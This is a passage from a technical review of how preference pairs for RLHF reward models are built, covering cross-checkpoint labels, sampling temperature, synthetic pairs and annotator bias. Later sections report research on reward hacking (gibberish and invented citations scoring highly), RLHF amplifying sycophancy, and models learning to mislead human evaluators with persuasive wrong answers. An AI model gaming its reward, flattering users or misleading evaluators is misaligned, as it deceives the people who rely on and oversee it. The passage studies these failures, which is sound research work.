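r_new(y) = log[π_new(y)/π_old(y)].

Suppose the update had found the best policy for the old reward model, with a KL penalty measured from π_old. The earlier formula for that policy then gives r_new(y) = r_old(y)/β plus a constant. The new reward model would therefore rank every response exactly as the old one did, and its training would have added no information about what people prefer.

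Assumed labels also don't measure how much the policy improved. The ideal margin, averaged over pairs of new and old responses, equals the KL divergence of π_new from π_old plus the KL divergence of π_old from π_new. A policy that had moved 19 nats from its ancestor, as one of Stiennon and colleagues' policies did, would therefore be scored as at least 19 points better, even if people disliked the change.

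Actual training does not reach these ideal solutions, so the gains that Shi and colleagues found are possible. The policy learns from scores on thousands of prompts, so scattered errors in those scores may partly cancel while more consistent preferences remain. Knowing that a response came from the newer policy could then predict its quality better than the old reward model's score for that response. But averaging does not remove a consistent error, such as the bonus for invented citations. The policy learns this error across all prompts, and the assumed labels then reinforce it.

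The filter cannot catch this kind of error because it relies on the old reward model. In the citation example, the newer answer usually scores 1.5 points higher, so the pair passes easily. Shi and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the artificial labels are unbiased, which is the point in dispute.

One of their own experiments shows the assumption failing. They split the policy's training prompts into four parts and ran four rounds.

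| Round | Win rate over the previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still scored the newer policy's response higher in most comparisons, although the policy had become worse by GPT-4's judgement. The 60% rule stopped training at the right time, and Shi and colleagues kept the policy from the third round. However, this was a single run, and they had set the threshold with the first round's win rate in mind. When a policy is overoptimized, its win rate under the reward model may not fall even if its quality does.

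### What human labels would change

An annotator who reads both responses can prefer the one from the older checkpoint, so in principle the label depends on what the responses contain, not on which checkpoint wrote them. With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, the best fit would match the annotators' own scores, up to a constant, whichever pair of checkpoints supplied the responses.

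In the citation example, the reward model gives the newer answer an 82% chance of winning when only that answer has a citation. Annotators would choose it in about 38% of these comparisons, so in a single training step the loss gradient from their labels pushes the margin down by 0.44 on average, correcting the error. If training instead assumes that the newer answer wins, the gradient on the same pairs pushes the margin up by 0.18 and strengthens the error.

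Human labels also limit the size of the correction. If annotators choose the newer policy's response 60% of the time, a reward margin of about 0.4 fits their choices. A developer who can't afford to label every pair could label a few hundred to check whether annotators usually prefer the newer policy's response before treating it as the better one in every pair.

Accurate labels may still not be enough when training repeats many times. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the policy's latest responses become the reward model's next training data. In the pairwise version, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy, so these are effectively cross-checkpoint pairs. The labels follow true human preferences.

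Gauthier and colleagues start from the familiar problem that the policy moves partly toward responses the reward model overrates. New labels correct the reward model on those responses, but the policy may already have moved on to other overrated ones. They call it "alignment collapse" when this cycle leads to highly scored responses of low quality and retraining reinforces the errors.

They attribute the problem to a term that standard reinforcement learning leaves out. The policy's responses affect its current score, but they also determine what the next reward model learns. For a reward model trained directly on quality scores, a simple approximation of the missing term is

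−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where U(y) is the true quality of response y and ∇r(y) is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The term lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones, most strongly where new data would easily change the score.

In a toy experiment, each "response" was a point in ten-dimensional space, and true quality peaked at a single point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the true quality of the 50 most recent samples. Because these scores were absolute, there was no undetermined offset between old and new responses. The policy still drifted away from the peak after first moving toward it. Adding the missing term prevented the drift.

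Simpler changes also helped. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse. Keeping all past samples let the policy approach the best location even with the small network, but keeping only 500 did not reliably help. A small reward model trained only on recent samples can probably lose an old correction while learning a new one. A developer who adds cross-checkpoint labels should therefore keep the earlier labels, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

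Gauthier and colleagues also tried their correction on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses and learned from the highest-scoring one. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. This version needed access to the true preferences when choosing responses. A version without it won 55%, which is only weak evidence of a benefit because nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

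The "true" preferences in this test came from the frozen copy, based on the probability it assigned to each response, and not from humans. The results also compare two trained policies with each other, so they don't show whether ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start. The danger of collapse with large reward models and human labels is therefore mostly theoretical. Gauthier and colleagues note that a similar analysis applies when both responses depend on the current policy, so the danger isn't specific to cross-checkpoint pairs.

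### Recognising the source instead of the quality

The main objection to cross-checkpoint pairs is that a reward model can predict the labels without learning what makes a response good. If the RL policy wins 90% of comparisons, a reward model that only recognises the policy's style will be right 90% of the time, and its average loss will be 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At a win rate of 60%, recognising the style reduces the loss only to 0.67, so this shortcut lowers the loss more as the policy improves on its ancestor.

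Human labels don't rule this out. With unlimited data, training would eventually penalise a reward model for ignoring the cases in which the ancestor wins, but real datasets are limited, and a distinctive turn of phrase may be easier to learn than accuracy. The resulting reward model would be of little use in reinforcement learning, because all the current policy's responses would get roughly the same bonus for their style, and that bonus cancels in the update. If the policy could exaggerate that style, its score would also rise without any improvement in quality.

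Testing the reward model on held-out same-policy pairs would reveal the shortcut, since a model that recognises only the source can do no better than chance on them. The shortcut also works on held-out cross-checkpoint pairs, so accuracy on those wouldn't reveal it. Including same-policy pairs in training makes the shortcut less useful. Comparing the policy with a more recent checkpoint could also help, because neither would win too often, but it gives less information about the run as a whole.

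This went badly in an early experiment with unrelated models. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) collected responses to 52,000 instructions from GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT. They labelled the stronger model's response as preferred without anyone reading the pair, because GPT-4 beat InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons on a public leaderboard. They then trained a reward model from LLaMA on such pairs and used PPO to train a policy against it.

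The PPO policy won none of its comparisons with the supervised baselines. One prompt asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe. The policy answered with an unreadable string of food words and fragments, which the reward model scored at 34.6, while it scored a supervised model's coherent recipe at 22.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin corresponds to odds of about 250,000 to 1 in favour of the unreadable answer.

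Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had overfitted to superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. The formula for assumed labels may explain how that could produce such an extreme score. The ideal reward model for these pairs measures how much more probable a response is under GPT-4 than under InstructGPT. Neither model would be likely to write the gibberish, so the training pairs contained almost no information about how to score it. Reinforcement learning then found a region where the reward model extrapolated badly.

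Some of the trouble may have come from the PPO setup. When Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model with two from the OpenAssistant project, the policy's answers were coherent but still won only 36% of comparisons with a supervised baseline. The OpenAssistant models also differed in size and training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labelling by source.

DPO worked well on the same kinds of pairs. It did best of the three on GPT-4 against InstructGPT, the pair with the largest gap. Starting from a model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, the DPO policy won 70.4% of comparisons with the ChatGPT baseline. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the given responses and does not search for new ones with high scores, which may be why it worked despite these labels. The Qwen pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* later showed the same contrast.

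Pairs from an RL policy and its ancestor should carry less of this risk, because the two checkpoints are more alike and annotators don't automatically prefer the newer one.

### Learning to tell policies apart on purpose

Recognising the source of a response can also be useful. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to do this, using a method called POLAR. A POLAR reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores how alike the two responses are.

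In the first stage, one randomly chosen policy writes two responses to a prompt, A₁ and A₂, and another policy writes one, B. With A₁ as the reference, the reward model learns to score A₂ above B by minimising

−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)).

The responses came from 184 policies, and no one judged which responses were better. Of the policies, 106 were open models from several families and 78 were checkpoints of one model, InternLM3-8B-base, so the reward model also had to distinguish between stages of that model's training.

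The shortcut that ruined the 2023 reward model doesn't help here. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus m to responses in one policy's style, regardless of the reference. The bonus lowers the loss when that policy wrote the reference and raises it when the other policy did, and both cases are equally likely. The average loss from the bonus alone is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], which is lowest when m is zero. The reward model therefore has to learn how the candidate relates to the reference instead of favoring one policy's style.

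The second stage uses human preferences. A single policy generates three responses to a prompt, and annotators rank them. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reference, and the policy receives a higher reward for responses that resemble it.

Dou and colleagues support the approach by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy. They show that, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the initial policy. A model that can recognise the desired policy's responses therefore contains the information needed to train toward them. Assumed labels have the same structure, but in their case the desired policy is whatever the last update produced. POLAR's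 reference lets the developer specify the target separately.

Dou and colleagues used PPO to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct against several reward models and averaged its results over 20 benchmarks. The untrained policy scored 56.49.

| Reward model used for training | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without a reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With a reference, without the first stage | 59.45 | 60.76 |
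| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The first stage added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one, more than the reference alone did. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference responses left its average at 56.44, so the gains did not come simply from imitating good answers. Reward models without the first stage predicted human preferences nearly as well as the full versions but were less useful in reinforcement learning, so accuracy on labelled pairs did not reflect the full benefit of the first stage.

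POLAR supports comparing different policies, but it does not show that cross-checkpoint preference labels are safe. Its comparisons between policies include no judgement of quality, and its human rankings are of responses from the same policy. Dou and colleagues didn't measure how much the 78 checkpoints contributed. A drawback of the method is that it needs a reference response for every prompt used in reinforcement learning.

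## What sampling temperature does to a pair

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses alike, and sampling from a second checkpoint is one way to restore some contrast between them. Raising the sampling temperature takes fewer resources because it needs no second model. Meta varied the temperature when it collected pairs for Llama 2. But a higher temperature changes a pair in several ways, and not all of them help the reward model.

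### From one token to a whole response

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Sampling at temperature T has the same effect as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so its two responses to the same prompt are identical and annotators have nothing to compare.

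Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1. The chance that two independent samples are the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.82.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Two samples coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.965 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 82% |
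| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 53% |

A response contains many such choices. If there were 20, all independent and with these probabilities, two responses would be identical 72% of the time at temperature 0.5, 2% of the time at 1, and about three times in a million at 2. Real choices depend on each other, because once two responses differ by one word, each continues from its own text. A different opening sentence can therefore lead to a different answer, while a different adjective near the end changes very little.

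### The same temperature after reinforcement learning

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how strongly preference training can narrow a policy. Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting policy writes each half the time, and 80% of people prefer the first. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the first response 99.9999% of the time. At temperature 1, the two responses would then differ in about two of every million pairs sampled.

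A temperature of 10 would restore the 80/20 split if the two responses differed in a single token. But temperature applies to every token, and at 10 the model in the example above would sample its least likely candidate 28% of the time.

Training runs stop short of this optimum, but results from the OpenAI summarisation project suggest a similar effect. Stiennon and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. Their RL policies scored slightly below the supervised models at temperature 0 but above them at higher temperatures. ROUGE is a poor measure of quality, but the most likely explanation is that the supervised models gave more probability to unsuitable words, so the same temperature harmed their summaries more.

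Even when a pair's responses come from two checkpoints sampled at the same temperature of 1, part of the RL policy's advantage may come from making fewer random slips. That part would disappear if the developer deployed either model at temperature 0. To find out which checkpoint would serve users better, the developer should sample both at the temperature users will get.

### Useful contrast and visible damage

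Suppose the second token in the example starts a sound alternative, such as a different detail in a summary, and the third token is a mistake. Pairs of 20-choice responses then divide as follows.

| Temperature | Identical, no mistakes | Different, no mistakes | A mistake in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 1 | 2% | 43% | 55% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

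Pairs in the middle column, where annotators choose between two sound responses, are most common at a moderate temperature. The exact temperature depends on the invented numbers, but the share of these pairs would rise and then fall with temperature in a similar way for any policy that gives sound alternatives more probability than mistakes.

Pairs with a mistake still have some value. If reinforcement learning samples at temperature 1, the reward model will have to score the mistakes that the policy makes at that temperature. Mistakes that appear only at temperature 2 teach the reward model about text that the policy won't generate later.

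Pairs with a garbled response also take the place of pairs that would teach the reward model more. If a garbled sentence puts one response four points behind, 98% of annotators choose the other, and p(1 − p) falls to 0.018, about 7% of its value for an even split. The label then carries almost no information about how annotators value accuracy or tone. A reward model trained mainly on such pairs could do well on held-out pairs of the same kind by detecting garbled text, but it would have learned little about ranking two fluent answers, which is mostly what it has to do once the policy stops writing garbled ones.

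Stiennon and colleagues got their best summaries at temperature 0, which they used in their final human evaluations. That setting is useless for making same-policy pairs because the policy gives the same summary each time. For their best-of-N summaries, which need variety, they sampled at 0.7. They also tried nucleus sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before each draw, but their test was too small to show whether it was better than a moderate temperature. Pairs of high-temperature samples from one RL policy were hard to label, and their researchers agreed on these least often.

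Preference training may leave little room to raise the temperature. Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. At the ordinary temperature, the stories were fluent but often reused the same name for the doctor. At 1.4, they varied more but contained many non-words, and one story turned into fragments of code. Beyond about 1.5, the responses were nearly always nonsense. At the highest temperatures, a language-model judge even rated their content as less diverse.

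This result is about DPO policies, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any policy. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 1.4, their combined share rises to 34%, and drawing a few of them can ruin a response.

Cutting off unlikely tokens helps, and it let Slocum and colleagues use higher temperatures. They also propose a different training objective that separates the KL penalty into a part that rewards variety and a part that keeps responses plausible under the starting model. In theory, this acts like a temperature on whole responses, so the most probable response stays the most probable. It gave a better balance of quality and diversity than ordinary temperature on all nine combinations of measures, and beat every sampling method on six. However, the developer has to train a policy with this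 objective, and if reinforcement learning then uses a different policy, the pairs are no longer on-policy.

A developer can also add randomness only where it changes the content. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model first write a short intent and then a response that follows it. In its DPO experiments, sampling the intent at a higher temperature than the response gave higher reward at the same level of diversity, and the gain exceeded 25% at some levels. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a classifier that switches between temperature 0 and a high temperature during generation. This worked better than switching based on the model's uncertainty about the next token. The two responses still form a same-policy pair if the developer samples both by the same procedure.

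### Collection, training and deployment

Labels on current-policy pairs are useful because the responses resemble those that reinforcement learning will compare. Changing the sampling temperature weakens that resemblance. In the 20-choice example, sampling at 0.7 moves the policy 0.6 nats from its distribution at temperature 1, and sampling at 2 moves it 3.6 nats. One of the RL policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved a similar distance, 3.8 nats, from the supervised model it started from. But reinforcement learning moves a policy toward higher-scoring responses, while a higher temperature moves it toward unlikely words.

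Matching the sampling temperature is difficult when training and deployment use different ones. Reinforcement learning usually samples at or near temperature 1 so that the policy explores, while developers often deploy the finished model at a lower temperature. The DPO experiments in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) used 0.7 in training and 0.25 in testing.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, used two top-p settings during reinforcement learning at ByteDance. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Half of the samples used 0.7, to match deployment, and half used 1.0, to explore. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.7 leaves only the first token, so two samples would always be identical.

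The same compromise could work for collecting labels, though Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a single setting. A developer who tries it should use one setting for both responses in each pair, so that the setting can't predict the winner.

### Few direct experiments

Few published experiments seem to vary the temperature used to sample the responses in a reward model's training pairs and then evaluate the resulting reward model. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly varies a related temperature setting instead.

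*InCo-DPO* (2025) comes closest to testing this on pairs, though it trains a policy directly with DPO. Raising the policy's sampling temperature hardly changed the average reward of its responses but widened the reward gap between the chosen and rejected ones. At low temperatures, the responses were too similar and training underfitted, while higher temperatures produced more tokens that didn't fit the current policy. Pairs sampled at low temperatures would also have too little contrast for training a reward model, but the best temperature for that could be different.

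*IRPM* (2026) studies a reward model that writes out its judgements, but it varies the temperature for sampling those judgements, not the responses being judged. Low temperatures made the judgements too similar to provide useful comparisons, and high temperatures made the scores noisy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for GRPO on mathematics problems, where a policy sampled at 0.6 learned more slowly than one sampled at 1.0.

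*AMPO* (2025) reports that performance on AlpacaEval 2 generally fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. One policy can't write two different responses at temperature 0, so this sweep probably varied the temperature at which the trained policy answered the benchmark's questions. If so, the result supports using low temperatures in deployment but doesn't show how temperature affects pairs.

### Drawing many samples and choosing two

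A developer can also get contrast at a moderate temperature by drawing more samples. If the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The best and worst of five differ by 2.3, and the best and worst of 200 by 5.5. All of these responses still come from the policy at the chosen temperature.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes West-of-N, which uses this idea to train reward models. An existing reward model scores a pool of responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and the reward model is trained on these pairs. Like Mutual-Taught, West-of-N can reinforce a consistent error in the existing reward model, though that model is more likely to rank two responses correctly when their scores are far apart.

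Selecting from a larger pool also finds more responses that the reward model overrates. Xu and colleagues encountered this when choosing a fixed response for each prompt to compare with the policy's responses. The trained policy's average score was 39.2 when the fixed response was a single random sample, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 samples, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. They attribute the small decline from 30 to 50 samples to unreliable high scores, though a difference of half a point could also be chance.

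Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how much contrast is best for DPO. They sampled 200 responses per prompt at temperature 0.8 and scored them with a reward model. They kept seven: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. Pairing the seven in every possible way gave 21 datasets, and they trained four models on each. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for some of the pairings.

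| Chosen against rejected | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Best against μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Best against worst | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Best against μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ | 19.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 32.6% |

Training on pairs of two excellent responses improved the models very little. A large gap in quality between the two responses helped, but three of the models scored two to five points lower when the rejected response was the worst one than when it was one at μ − 2σ. For Mistral instruct, the difference was under a point.

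Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme pairs make training too easy. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but worse policies, which is consistent with overfitting. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, although that loss depends on the policy's own probabilities.

Another possibility is that the worst of 200 responses is often obviously broken. In a normal distribution, the worst of 200 is on average only about three quarters of a standard deviation below μ − 2σ. If such a small difference lowers results by up to five points, the worst responses may be bad in a different way from the poor ones. This would fit the concern about visible damage, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it.

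Reward models may tolerate larger gaps. Melikidze and colleagues paired the best and worst of 30 responses to each prompt and trained a reward model that performed nearly as well as their best one, but the 30 responses came from 30 different models. Nobody appears to have repeated Xiao and colleagues' experiment with a reward model and samples from one policy.

### Writing the second response to order

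*RMBoost* uses instructions to make the two responses in a pair differ. A language model writes one response, then is instructed to rewrite it to be either better or worse on a few aspects, such as accuracy or coverage. In one example, the first summary of a Reddit post includes the detail that a couple had already called a breakdown service when a police officer summoned an expensive tow truck. The worse version is still fluent but leaves out the breakdown service.

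Temperature can't target a particular quality in this way. The two summaries share most of their content, so the label is better evidence about coverage than it would be if the tone and length had also changed. Shen and colleagues describe the method as reducing label noise but introducing some distribution shift. The second response comes from a different prompt, so these are not same-policy pairs, and the reward model could learn to recognise the style of deliberately worsened text.

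Researchers compared four ways of making artificial pairs, using Google's PaLM 2-L to write the responses. They trained four reward models on each method's pairs and tested them on held-out pairs from three existing datasets. The accuracies below are averages over the four reward models.

| Training pairs | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses, labelled by a language model | 56.2% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
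| West-of-N | 58.4% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Responses to a "good" and a "bad" prompt | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.2% |
| RMBoost | 60.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| The dataset's existing pairs | 65.4% | 87.4% | 74.3% |

Every method that deliberately created a contrast between the two responses did better than labelling two ordinary responses. RMBoost did only slightly better than the two-prompt method. No artificial set matched the existing pairs, which resembled the test pairs more closely. Adding RMBoost pairs to the existing ones raised average accuracy by two to four points, while adding ordinary responses labelled by a language model lowered it by one to four points.

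These tests favour methods that teach large differences, particularly on UltraFeedback, where every test pair had a rating gap of at least 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues therefore also had each reward model pick the best of nine responses from a single supervised model, which is closer to what reinforcement learning requires. The RMBoost reward model's picks won between 60% and 80% of comparisons with picks by models trained on the other artificial sets. A Gemini model trained on each dataset's existing labels judged the comparisons, so any bias in those labels could have affected the results.

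## How annotator bias enters each kind of pair

A judge or reward model trained on people's labels picks up the biases in those labels. How strongly a bias affects the labels depends on how the two responses in a pair differ, which depends partly on where the responses came from.

### Bias and noise

If annotators click the wrong button on one comparison in ten, a response that should win 75% of the time wins 70%. The better response still wins more often, and extra labels make this clearer. Random mistakes would make the worse response win more often only if they affected more than half of the labels.

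Annotator bias can lead a reward model to score the worse response in a pair higher. If annotators give extra credit for length, a slightly worse but much longer response may win most of its comparisons, and adding labels only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model.

Bai and colleagues' results from Anthropic's early assistant suggest both effects. In a test of about 320 comparisons, their crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often, probably because training averaged out some individual mistakes.

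But that reward model also made consistent errors. In each of its three most confident mistakes on another test, it preferred a misleading answer that sounded thorough to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections to a reply that the assistant didn't know. People had written both responses, so they were unlike the training data, which may partly explain the error.

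### Length bias in the two-feature example

In the earlier two-feature example, the RL policy's responses are on average 0.5 units better and 2 units longer than the supervised model's. Suppose annotators give 1 point per unit of quality and 0.3 points per unit of length, although length adds nothing to true quality. The table shows the effect of this bias at the average difference between the checkpoints.

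| What annotators reward | Margin | RL policy's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.5 | 62% |
| Length only | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both | 1.1 | 75% |

More than half of the combined margin comes from bias, so a developer who took the 75% win rate as a measure of quality would estimate the improvement at 1.1 points, more than twice its true size. If reinforcement learning had made the responses longer but no better, the policy would still win 65% of the time.

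Individual pairs vary around these averages. If the features follow normal distributions, the bias changes which response most annotators prefer in about 16% of cross-checkpoint pairs, 9% of pairs of supervised samples and 6% of pairs of RL samples. Two RL responses usually differ in length by less than half a unit, so the bias adds less than 0.15 to the margin and changes the winner only when their quality is nearly equal. Almost all the changes in cross-checkpoint pairs favor the RL policy.

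With enough labels, a reward model that fits the annotators' choices will learn the same weight of 0.3 for length from either kind of pair, so same-policy pairs do not remove the bias. Estimating that weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 120 cross-checkpoint labels or about 2,200 labels on pairs of RL samples. Stiennon and colleagues collected 8,665 comparisons between two samples from one RL policy, which would be more than enough in this simple case. A real reward model has many more features to learn, so it may need more labels.

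The bias is also harder to notice in same-policy data. Annotators would prefer the longer of two RL responses only about 52% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake this for chance.

### How reinforcement learning amplifies a bias

A length gap between the two checkpoints often comes from annotator bias. If annotators prefer longer responses, the reward model learns to score them higher, and reinforcement learning makes the policy's responses longer. The checkpoints then differ most on features that the reward model scores highly and the policy can easily change.

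Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this effect. Let g be any feature of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If the policy reaches the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the average of g changes by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. When the penalty is strong, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. A feature therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany high scores, whether or not it deserves them.

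If the features are independent and normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, each feature's average moves by its weight times its variance, divided by β. Both features have a variance of 1 in the supervised model, so a gain of 2 in length and 0.5 in quality would mean that the reward model weighted length four times as heavily as quality, far more than the annotators did. The numbers are invented, but a real reward model could exaggerate a bias this way because length is much easier to measure than accuracy.

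Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, works similarly. Shapira and colleagues point out that only "mixed" pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can teach a reward model to score agreement higher than correction. The share of mixed pairs depends on which models the responses come from. Suppose the supervised model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and the RL policy 90% of the time. Then 42% of pairs are mixed when both responses come from the supervised model, 18% when both come from the RL policy, and 66% when one comes from each.

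The RL policy wrote the agreeing response in 63 of those 66 percentage points. Labels on cross-checkpoint pairs therefore quickly reinforce the policy's habit of agreeing if annotators like agreement, but are the fastest way to fix it if annotators prefer correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N increased, best-of-N sampling chose agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

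This confirms that the direction of the scores predicts the direction of the change. It doesn't prove that biased annotators caused the high scores, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer may also score a confident wrong one highly. The responses were also written to instructions, so the two groups may differ in ways that ordinary samples would not.

### Length in human preferences

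To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, and they required their models' summaries to stay below 48. The RL policies still learned to write close to the limit. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the RL policy and the supervised model. After an adjustment for length, annotators still preferred the RL policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before.

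A longer summary can include more of what matters, so not all of this effect is bias. The same researchers also had annotators rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23, while the human-written reference summaries averaged 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their advantage from 0.69 points to 0.14.

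The researchers then examined 20 cases in which annotators strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The annotators had good reasons for many of these choices, even though length predicted them.

### Dead links, agreement and convincing mistakes

Annotators are more clearly wrong when they reward false information. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, even though dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to detect. If reinforcement learning made such links common, human annotators labeling cross-checkpoint pairs would confirm the reward model's mistake,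 as in the earlier example of invented citations.

Annotators also reward agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a problem in a deployed model to too much weight on short-term preference signals. This fits the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but the account does not show whether pairs from one checkpoint or two would have been safer.

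A policy can also learn to make mistakes that people fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge model answers from before and after reinforcement learning. For questions about long stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct, using a model's answer and argument. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had written the response.

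Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong response when both models were wrong.

| Task and reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
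| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These evaluators judged one response at a time, but the results suggest what could happen with pairs. Suppose an annotator compares two wrong answers, picks the one they would have accepted, and guesses when they would have accepted both or neither. With the rates in the first row, the RL policy's answer would win 62% of the time. An improvement of half a point in true quality would also produce that win rate.

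The size of the effect is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to be correct, so it has a strong incentive to become persuasive.

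When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy in the general reward-model setting rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In a further test, they kept the new model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing stories can't fully explain that pattern.

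The original human data still show that people can miss well-argued mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish the ratings of paid annotators from those of ordinary users, which they say have led deployed systems to mislead.

### AI annotators

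Language models can label pairs quickly and cheaply, but they have biases too. One is self-preference, in which a model gives higher marks to text that resembles its own. If a judge adds 0.4 points to any response in its own style, that response beats an equally good one in a different style 60% of the time. The two responses in a same-policy pair usually have similar styles, so most of the bonus cancels. In a cross-model pair, the bonus can consistently favor one source.

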